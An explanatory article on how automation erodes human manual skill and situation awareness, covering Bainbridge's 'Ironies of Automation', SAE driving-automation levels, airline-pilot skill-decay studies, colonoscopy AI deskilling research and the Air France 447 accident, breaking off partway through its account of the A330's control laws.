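# Handover and fallback design when automation erodes manual skill

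## What are handover and fallback, and why does lost skill matter to them?

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and keeps a gap to the car in front. When slush covers the radar sensor on a motorway, a dashboard message appears, the feature switches off, and the driver has to work the pedals again. Most people manage this easily because they used the pedals ten minutes earlier and were watching the road anyway. Taking over is harder when the automation does more of the job and does it for longer. Airliners, hospitals and the newer kinds of automated car all depend, in some form, on a machine doing the work nearly all the time and a person being there for the rest.

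A *handover* is the return of control from automation to a person. The *takeover* is the person's part of the handover, which consists of noticing a change, understanding it, and acting. A *fallback mode* is the reduced or manual operation that a system enters when its normal automation cannot continue. A fallback does not always involve a handover. The driver in the slush falls back to ordinary driving with the pedals, but a car can also steer itself slowly to the hard shoulder without help. The *time budget* is the time between the signal to take over and the moment by which the person must act. In cars it is short, and was seven seconds in *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, a driving-simulator study.

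### Planned and sudden handovers

Some handovers are predictable. A car that can drive itself only on motorways has to return control at the exit, and because the exit is on the map, the car can alert the driver early. Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, call these scheduled handovers and complain that researchers have neglected them in favour of sudden ones, although anyone who uses such a car will meet them on ordinary trips. If the alert comes too early, however, the driver may ignore it and pick another moment to take over.

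A sudden handover happens when lane markings fade, a sensor fails or, as on Air France flight 447 in 2009, an autopilot disconnects over the ocean. The person taking over has had no chance to prepare, and something is usually wrong already.

A handover may also begin without a signal. ISO's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) covers handovers that the driver starts after noticing that the automation has reached a limit. The driver must notice the limit unaided, and there is no time budget in the usual sense because no signal marks its start. McCall, McGee and colleagues (2019), in *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations*, classify handovers by who starts them and, separately, by how urgent they are.

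### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why handovers go badly is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about control rooms, where operators monitor and correct a continuous process. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, counted some 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by late 2016. Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, writes that when the paper appeared, managers, designers and regulators were calling for human operators to be removed to eliminate human error, following the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station.

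Bainbridge's first reply was that this fails even at its own aim. Designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also leaves that operator every task the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers often give little thought to supporting the operator in doing them. They amount to monitoring the automation and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

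Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that the fine judgement of how much to adjust, and when, suffers most. An expert who has spent a long time watching a machine do the work may therefore have become something like a beginner again.

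Out-of-practice operators can no longer act ahead of the process, so they have to make a change and wait to see what it does. If the result looks odd, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was wrong. They then have to correct their own corrections, which adds work when they already have too much to do.

The timing of the handover makes all of this worse, because the automation handles the normal cases and the operator takes over when something is abnormal and the right actions are unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the operator at that moment should have more skill than average and less to do, but automation tends to leave the operator with less skill and more to do.

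Knowledge, like manual skill, fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Writers on automation now distinguish *deskilling*, the loss of a skill a person once had, from *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the task from the start of training.

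Bainbridge thought the monitoring half of the job was close to impossible. Laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks wrong until the process is beyond control. When a computer makes decisions faster and on more information than a person could, the person cannot check them as they happen.

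Her last irony follows from the rest. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier findings and her knowledge of control rooms, and ran no experiment for the paper. The studies behind the point about smooth and swinging control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They show that skill matters, but not how quickly it fades, because they did not follow the same people through years of disuse. Bainbridge put no figure on the decay, but later researchers measured it, and their results differ a good deal from one kind of skill to another.

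### Skill, awareness and readiness

A person who takes over badly may be short of quite different things, and they disappear at very different speeds.

Skill takes months or longer to fade. *Situation awareness*, which means knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing and what will happen next, can go within minutes of turning to something else. Bainbridge called much of this "working storage", meaning the predictions and decisions an operator holds in mind about the process, as opposed to raw readings. It takes time to build, and she noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Readiness to act is more basic and means having hands near the controls, a usable posture and attention free to respond. A person can lose it in the few seconds it takes to pick up a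 phone.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Part 2 of ISO's technical report on driver performance (2020) lists knowledge and experience among a driver's lasting attributes, and groups situation awareness with posture, drowsiness and mind wandering under "readiness/availability". It is useful for designers to split that second group, because drivers get their hands back on the wheel sooner than they regain an understanding of the situation. Wintersberger and colleagues similarly say that a driver has "sufficient" control once physically able to steer and manage speed, but "full" control only once situation awareness is complete. They note that few studies measure the time drivers take to reach full control.

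*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than a tenth of its travel. A driver can do either without knowing that there is a lorry in the next lane. The review also cites two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically back to the controls did not change significantly between traffic situations, but the time to a deliberate input varied strongly with the driver and the situation. This is roughly what one would expect if getting back to the controls is close to a reflex and deliberate input depends on working out what is going on.

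"Out of the loop" is the usual phrase for a person in this state, but Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) note in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* that people who use it disagree about what it means. They define it by whether the driver is physically in control and how closely the driver is monitoring the situation. This definition doesn't include skill, so a driver can be fully in the loop and still be badly out of practice.

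Lack of readiness and lack of skill need different remedies, and neither remedy can replace the other. An alarm can restore readiness if the person has time to put down whatever they were holding. A loud enough warning will bring a rusty pilot's hands to the controls in a second or two, but it won't restore the pilot's skill, which takes practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, in plants where that idea was laughable, time on a simulator. A crude simulator is enough for learning the basic behavior of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses.

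But a driver also needs to know what is happening on the road now, which past practice can't provide. A rally driver who has spent the past half hour watching a film is still highly skilled but has little idea where the other cars are. Unless drivers stay involved enough to keep track of the situation, they need time and good information to understand it again. Bainbridge therefore sorted failures by speed. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If the failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures of intermediate speed, well-practised manual responses can give the operator some extra time.

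The shortages also make each other worse. Someone who has to concentrate on holding the machine steady has less attention left for working out why they had to take over. A time budget tested on well-practised people may therefore be too short for the same people after a year of relying on the automation.

### Who is the fallback in an automated car?

In aviation and medicine, the person expected to take over is a trained professional on duty, but in a car it may be anyone with a licence. Whether a driver is expected to take over at all depends on the kind of automation. The common vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive), three of which matter for handovers.

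At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed. The driver is always the fallback, and must watch the road, supervise the system and be able to take over all the driving immediately.

At Level 3, the car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as motorway traffic jams, and the person in the driving seat need not supervise it. SAE International calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who must respond when the car issues a request to intervene or has an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre. The standard calls the required state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring with the example that someone who hears a telephone ring was not necessarily monitoring the telephone. After the request, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then either drives on or brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a stable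 stop. Some Level 3 cars can reach this condition alone in favourable circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee it.

At Level 4 the car performs the fallback itself. It must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, and the person inside is a passenger who may be asleep. The car can still prompt that passenger to drive, for instance when the motorway ends, but safety does not depend on whether the passenger takes over.

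Level 3 therefore puts the user in the most awkward position. They are free to stop watching, and so lose awareness of the situation, but as the fallback they must regain it within the time budget. The definition also assumes skill, describing a fallback-ready user as "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats that wording as the current consensus. But naming someone as the fallback does not keep them in practice. SAE International's own summary of the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that a role is what a person is expected to do under the system's design, not necessarily what they do. A driver who neglects the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver.

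### Comparing whole systems

None of this justifies doing everything by hand. People make mistakes without automation too, and they make many when tired or overloaded. Early experiments had mixed results. Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators were better at noticing system failures when controlling by hand than when monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better overall performance on a single simple task, but the autopilot did better in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator.

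The useful comparison is between one whole system, people and machines together, and another. Some invented figures show why. Suppose people working by hand make a serious error once in 10,000 hours. Suppose the automation that replaces them stops once in 100,000 hours, and that a person in good practice would fail to recover in a quarter of those cases. That gives one serious failure in 400,000 hours. Now let skill decay until the person fails half the time. The rate doubles, to one in 200,000 hours, and the automated system is still twenty times safer than manual work. (The sum leaves out errors the automation makes without stopping, which can be the worse problem.)

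The loss of skill has doubled the number of serious failures, but going back to manual work would multiply them by twenty. The figures also show where Bainbridge's last irony comes from. Better automation stops less often, which lowers the total number of serious failures, but it also gives people less practice, which raises the share of stops that end badly. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the skill fades and how much the recovery relies on it.

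## Which skills fade when automation does the work, and how fast?

Researchers have measured skill loss most carefully in pilots. Airline crews do nearly all their flying on autopilot, and a simulator can record exactly how far they stray when they fly by hand.

In one of the earliest studies, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and work the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly. But they had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) took this difference as their starting point in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated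 Cockpit*.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Airline pilots keep flying, so a four-month layoff is an imperfect guide to how their skills fade. They can switch the autopilot off now and then to practise, and airlines expect them to follow what the automation is doing and check it. To find out whether that was enough to maintain their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, all volunteers, through about five hours of tests in a full simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, 623 of them in the previous year.

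To test hand-eye skill, the researchers varied how much of the automation was on. In one condition the autopilot flew. In another the pilots flew by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the third they did *raw-data flying*, by hand and from the basic instruments, with neither autopilot nor computed steering guidance. The route stayed in the flight management computer throughout. To test thinking skill, the researchers then took that computer away, and the pilots had to find their own way from radio beacons and charts. An error meant being more than 10 knots off an assigned speed, more than 300 feet off an altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. (For navigation there were similar limits on headings and on missing a point along the route.)

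| Task | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival on autopilot: hold speed | 4 of 48 | 8% |
| Arrival on autopilot: hold altitude | 1 of 48 | 2% |
| Arrival on raw data: hold speed | 7 of 48 | 15% |
| Arrival on raw data: hold altitude | 5 of 48 | 10% |
| Arrival on raw data: stay on course | 1 of 48 | 2% |
| No navigation computer: tune the beacon | 1 of 16 | 6% |
| No navigation computer: reach assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 | 16% |
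| No navigation computer: set the final approach course | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| No navigation computer: find the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| No navigation computer: stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| No navigation computer: fly the right heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 | 38% |

The arrival went slightly less well by hand than on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Oddly, the pilots missed the most speeds (11 of 48) when they had the flight director and an automatic throttle to help them, and the researchers wondered whether some pilots misunderstood how that throttle behaves once the autopilot is off. The hardest phase was the missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Pilots on raw data missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds there, against 2 of 32 with the flight director. (That is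 how the figures stand in the paper's table. A sentence in its text has the two conditions the other way round.)

Navigation was much worse. Only one of the 16 pilots completed it without an error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure. Four read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then did not descend to it.

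The researchers also made some instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces such faults. When the altimeter on the pilot's own side began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never looked at the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did look. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. Fifteen of the 16 followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

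Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they inferred the loss from the pilots having once passed their training. The pilots had also practised one kind of skill more than the other. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but none ever navigated by beacons alone. Navigation may have faded more just because nobody had done it that way for years. Practice may not explain the whole difference, though, because only two of the pilots ever practised raw-data flying, yet the group still managed it fairly well on the arrival and the approach.

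### Long-haul crews and fine control

The best evidence that manual skills do fade comes from a larger experiment with more precise measurements. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach on raw data, which meant keeping two needles centred to follow the radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the angle of descent. The sample was divided equally among short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, with the autopilot on for most of each one.

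Fleet was the strongest predictor of how far a pilot strayed from the beams, and long-haul pilots strayed further. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than time since flight school, total hours or hours on the aircraft type did.

An earlier experiment from the same group gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared the two extremes. The 27 long-haul captains had about 15,000 flying hours each but had made 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, while the 30 short-haul first officers had about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Seven of the captains (26%) went outside the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with two of the first officers (7%), and the captains' typical error was more than twice as large on both beams. The airline rostered nearly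 all of the pilots onto the experiment, which avoided most of the bias that could arise if keen hand-flyers volunteered.

This comparison had confounds. The captains were 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, and their latest simulator sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had been practising manual flying. The 126-pilot study accounts for rank, and partly for age, by including captains and first officers from both fleets. It can't remove the difference between the aircraft, and every pilot worked for one European airline, as its follow-up, *Stirring the Pot*, makes clear.

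A 2009 analysis by Ebbatson, as described by Haslbeck and colleagues, also found that flying in the few weeks before the test influenced performance more than a pilot's total career hours. A captain with 15,000 hours can draw on that experience when deciding what to do, but it doesn't keep manual flying accurate.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found no such difference between fleets. An examiner graded 30 US airline pilots from 1 to 5 on five raw-data manoeuvres, with 4 as the standard for an airline licence. Average grades ranged from under 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for a take-off. The 12 wide-body pilots did no worse than the 18 narrow-body pilots, but a moderate difference would be easy to miss with groups that small and a five-point scale. More worryingly, every pilot agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and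 a missed approach on raw data. Most also agreed that their skills had declined, but they clearly did not know by how much.

The claim that hand skills last while thinking skills fade is only partly right. Much of the apparent conflict between studies arises because they counted errors differently. Casner and colleagues recorded a fault on the approach when a needle hit the end of its scale, so a pilot could lose a good deal of precision without committing one. The German experiments measured every small deviation and held pilots to a tighter limit. Thorough early training seems to preserve the ability to keep the aircraft roughly where it should be, while accuracy depends on practice in the last few weeks. The two kinds of skill also compete for attention. Gillen points out that pilots who fly well on basic instruments need less attention for it and have more left for everything else, so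 a decline in hand skills can show up as poor thinking.

Thinking skills do not fade evenly either. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a Honeywell study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) had 24 airline pilots fly seven simulated scenarios. Eight were current, eight had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. Gathering information, putting it together and making estimates appeared more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. The knowledge most at risk was of what the automation's modes do and how they interact. A pilot who has lost this knowledge will find it harder to take over from the autopilot. With eight pilots in each group, the results are tentative, and the researchers add that time away did not explain all of the differences.

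### The Polish colonoscopy study

Medicine's one famous result on deskilling concerns colonoscopy. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

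Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI polyp-detection system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Nineteen endoscopists performed these 1,443 colonoscopies. Each had done more than 2,000 in their career, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

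The number is striking, but the study's design cannot show that AI caused it. No centre went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain it. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The patients examined without AI were slightly younger in the second period (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which lowers the expected ADR, but more of them were men, which raises it. The analysis adjusted for age only as under or over 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

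The detection rate on the days when the AI was on is also revealing. It was 25.3%, which is higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but still below the 28.4% that the doctors had managed unaided in the autumn. Perhaps the doctors had become so much worse that even the AI could not bring them back to where they started. Or the patients who came off the waiting list simply had fewer adenomas to find, in which case nobody need have lost any skill. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% was itself not statistically significant after adjustment.)

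The loss was also uneven. At the two centres that started lowest, the rate fell from 21.7% to 20.9% and from 22.9% to 19.0%. At the two that started highest, it fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points. Among the endoscopists, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Budzyń and colleagues concede that part of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

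The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), and they found six cancers before and eight after. This suggests that any extra misses were mostly small growths, but the evidence is weak because advanced adenomas are rare and the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half in the rate at which doctors found them.

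### Lost skill or less effort?

Critics quickly raised most of these points. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the near-doubling of procedures could have left doctors hurried or tired. But the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the doctors had stopped doing screening ones, so they may not have been much busier overall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought some differences between the patients probably remained after adjustment. She also noted that the study lacked data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

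Osmani's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that three months is a very short time in which to lose a skill built up over 27 years, and the doctors may just have changed their habits. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may look less carefully when there are no boxes. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that clinicians may become less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support, and another in which endoscopists moved their eyes less with the AI on. Both effects appeared immediately, before any skill could have decayed. If the Polish result is a similar effect, it reflects a lapse of attention, which should pass much sooner than a real loss of skill.

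The letters to the journal mostly accepted the finding but argued about its meaning. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, called the change skill reallocation. They wrote that a doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this shift is not harmful in itself, but it becomes unsafe if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that the damage could be larger than the adenoma detection rate (ADR) shows, because the study left out sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that is harder to see. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that the effect might indeed be stronger for these lesions, and described their study as hypothesis-generating.

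### Japan and Norway

Two later studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. They tracked each group of doctors with a running total of results, which reveals gradual improvement or decline. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate of 25% or more kept improving over the three years, while those who started lower stayed about the same.

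The results from Japan and Poland may differ because of the length of the studies. If doctors' performance dips for a few months while they get used to the AI and then recovers, a three-month study might capture only the dip, while a three-year study could average it out. The Japanese doctors may also have tried harder because they were taking part in a study planned in advance, whereas the Polish researchers used existing records. The amount of unaided practice probably doesn't explain the difference, since doctors in both countries worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. For the same reason, neither study shows what happens to someone who uses AI every time.

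The change in patients seems to deserve more weight than the other explanations, because it is documented, happened at the right time, and would also explain why the rate was low on days with AI. Another possible explanation is that the best doctors have the most skill to lose. This fits the Polish centres, but in Japan the strong detectors improved.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) challenged the Japanese study, pointing out that doctors working without AI had found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They suspect that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group gives the rates without and with AI as 1.8% and 0.7% for cancers, and 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas. The corresponding counts are 31 and 16 cancers, and 79 and 72 high-grade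 adenomas. With 2,356 patients in each group, those percentages only make sense as shares of the growths found. Per patient, the rates of high-grade adenomas are nearly equal, and the gap in cancers narrows to about two to one. The group attributes the remaining gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients. This dispute concerns what doctors miss while using AI rather than whether their skills fade.

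The Norwegian study is the closest to a direct test because it included a period after the AI was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists before AI, with AI and after its removal. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which tracks the ADR but needs no laboratory result. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

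"No deskilling" slightly overstates these results. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study could have missed a modest loss. The phases also came in a fixed order with no comparison group, and most doctors did only 100 to 300 colonoscopies with AI. Still, the study followed the same doctors as they used AI and then worked without it, and it found nothing close to the Polish drop.

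Differences in how doctors use the AI may explain some of the variation. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, those in mid-career used the AI as a backstop, and most of the late-career doctors had found it distracting and stopped using it. Doctors at two hospitals with the same system could therefore have very different amounts of exposure to it.

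There is very little evidence on skill loss among clinicians outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. The mammography experiment examined what radiologists do while they expect help, and did not follow them over months or years of use. Despite the limited evidence, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news report for *Nature*.

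### Never-skilling

Never-skilling is harder to notice and study than deskilling because a trainee who has always worked with AI, unlike an experienced doctor, has no earlier standard of performance to compare against.

The best experimental evidence comes from programming. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which people must do when automation fails. The trial covered one task and one quiz, so it shows only that the group with the assistant learned less that day. It is reasonable to guess that they would end up as worse programmers, but the trial didn't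 test this.

Endoscopy trainees give the opposite result. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, over the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did alone and unaided. The AI-trained doctors had an ADR of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), where Levartovsky and Kopylov had feared the most harm. But with only three doctors in each group, the five-point gap in ADR could easily be luck, however many patients they saw, because endoscopists vary widely. In the Norwegian study, the six experienced doctors ranged from 12% to 37% before they used the AI.

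The seven less experienced doctors in Norway fell in between. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After the AI was removed, they were no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for their patients. This evidence is also limited, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they were not complete beginners.

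The findings from programming and endoscopy may not contradict each other. A coding assistant can produce the answer, and the user can accept it without working out why it is right. The endoscopy AI only marks a spot on the screen, and the trainee still has to steer the camera, judge whether the spot is a polyp, and remove it, so the AI may work more like a tutor pointing something out. If so, the danger of never-skilling depends on how much of the task is left to the learner. Nobody yet knows when trainees should start using the AI. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), who helped write the European endoscopy society's position on training, say in *Reply to Lei et al* that the lack of robust evidence limited them to raising awareness of the biases AI can cause.

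### What the speed of decay depends on

How long a manual skill lasts seems to depend heavily on how well the person first learned it. In laboratory tracking tasks, people who train for longer keep more of their performance after a break. All 16 Boeing 747 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues said they had had considerable training in raw-data flying before they ever relied on automation, and the researchers warn that their reassuring result for hand skills may not hold if flight schools cut that training back. We therefore can't use today's pilots to predict how well skills will last in pilots who learn with the automation on. Car drivers are a mixed case because most have years of manual driving experience but have only had to meet a standard of proficiency once, in their driving test.

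How fast a skill fades also depends on its type, and aviation rules reflect this. In the United States, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but a pilot who hasn't flown for six months may not fly on instruments.

No study here gives anything close to a decay curve for skill over time since practice. Fine control of an aircraft seems to vary with how much pilots have flown in the last few weeks, and Mengelkoch's pilots could no longer perform procedures reliably by four months. For the longest interval, Lenharo reports a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. For intervals in between, most of the evidence compares different people at one moment. Testing the same people every month would address this,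 but each test would also give them practice.

The least settled factor is how closely people follow the automation while it works. Roughly every two minutes during the 747 sessions, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time on raw data. Mind wandering had no measurable link with how well they flew by hand, but pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76).

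Casner and colleagues take this to mean that pilots get some practice while the automation flies only if they keep following the flight in their heads. With 16 pilots and one day of testing, the result could equally mean that some people are less attentive than others, whether the automation is on or off. If Casner and colleagues are right, supervising can itself be a form of practice, at least for the thinking part of the job. Bainbridge doubted that people could keep up such a watch for long, and Casner and colleagues are not sure that training can improve it.

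## What goes wrong when control is handed back without warning?

A pilot's fading skills do little harm while the autopilot works. The best-documented case of what can happen when it stops is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The original fault was a loss of airspeed readings that lasted about a minute. The autopilot switched itself off at night, at 35,000 feet, and within a minute the aircraft was stalling, although its engines and flight controls worked throughout.

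The main account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator. The BEA used the cockpit voice and data recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash. It investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

### From cruise to stall

The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other, who was monitoring, was 37, had 6,547 hours and also held a management job at the airline's operations centre. They were crossing a belt of tropical storms and had just turned slightly left, probably to avoid echoes on the weather radar.

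An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, all heated. In cloud dense with ice crystals, the crystals can enter a tube faster than the heater can clear them. The speed reading then drops sharply until they melt, usually within a minute or two. This probably happened to all three probes within a few seconds.

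The plane then stalled. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too steep and it loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the automatic throttle follows within seconds. The flight controls change to a fallback mode called alternate law. The aircraft rolls right. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. |
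| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose reaches 11° and the aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers after 29 seconds. Around this time the monitoring pilot tells his colleague several times to descend. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying sets full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
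| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet, then starts to fall. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40°. The stall warning stops. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16° up. |

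The BEA thought that by about 2:12 only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have saved the aircraft. Nobody had specified how long the crew should have to take over, but in practice they had under two minutes.

### The fallback the crew received

On the A330, a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules that Airbus calls control laws. In *normal law* the computers limit the aircraft's pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack, and how hard it can manoeuvre. The aircraft will not stall in normal law, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

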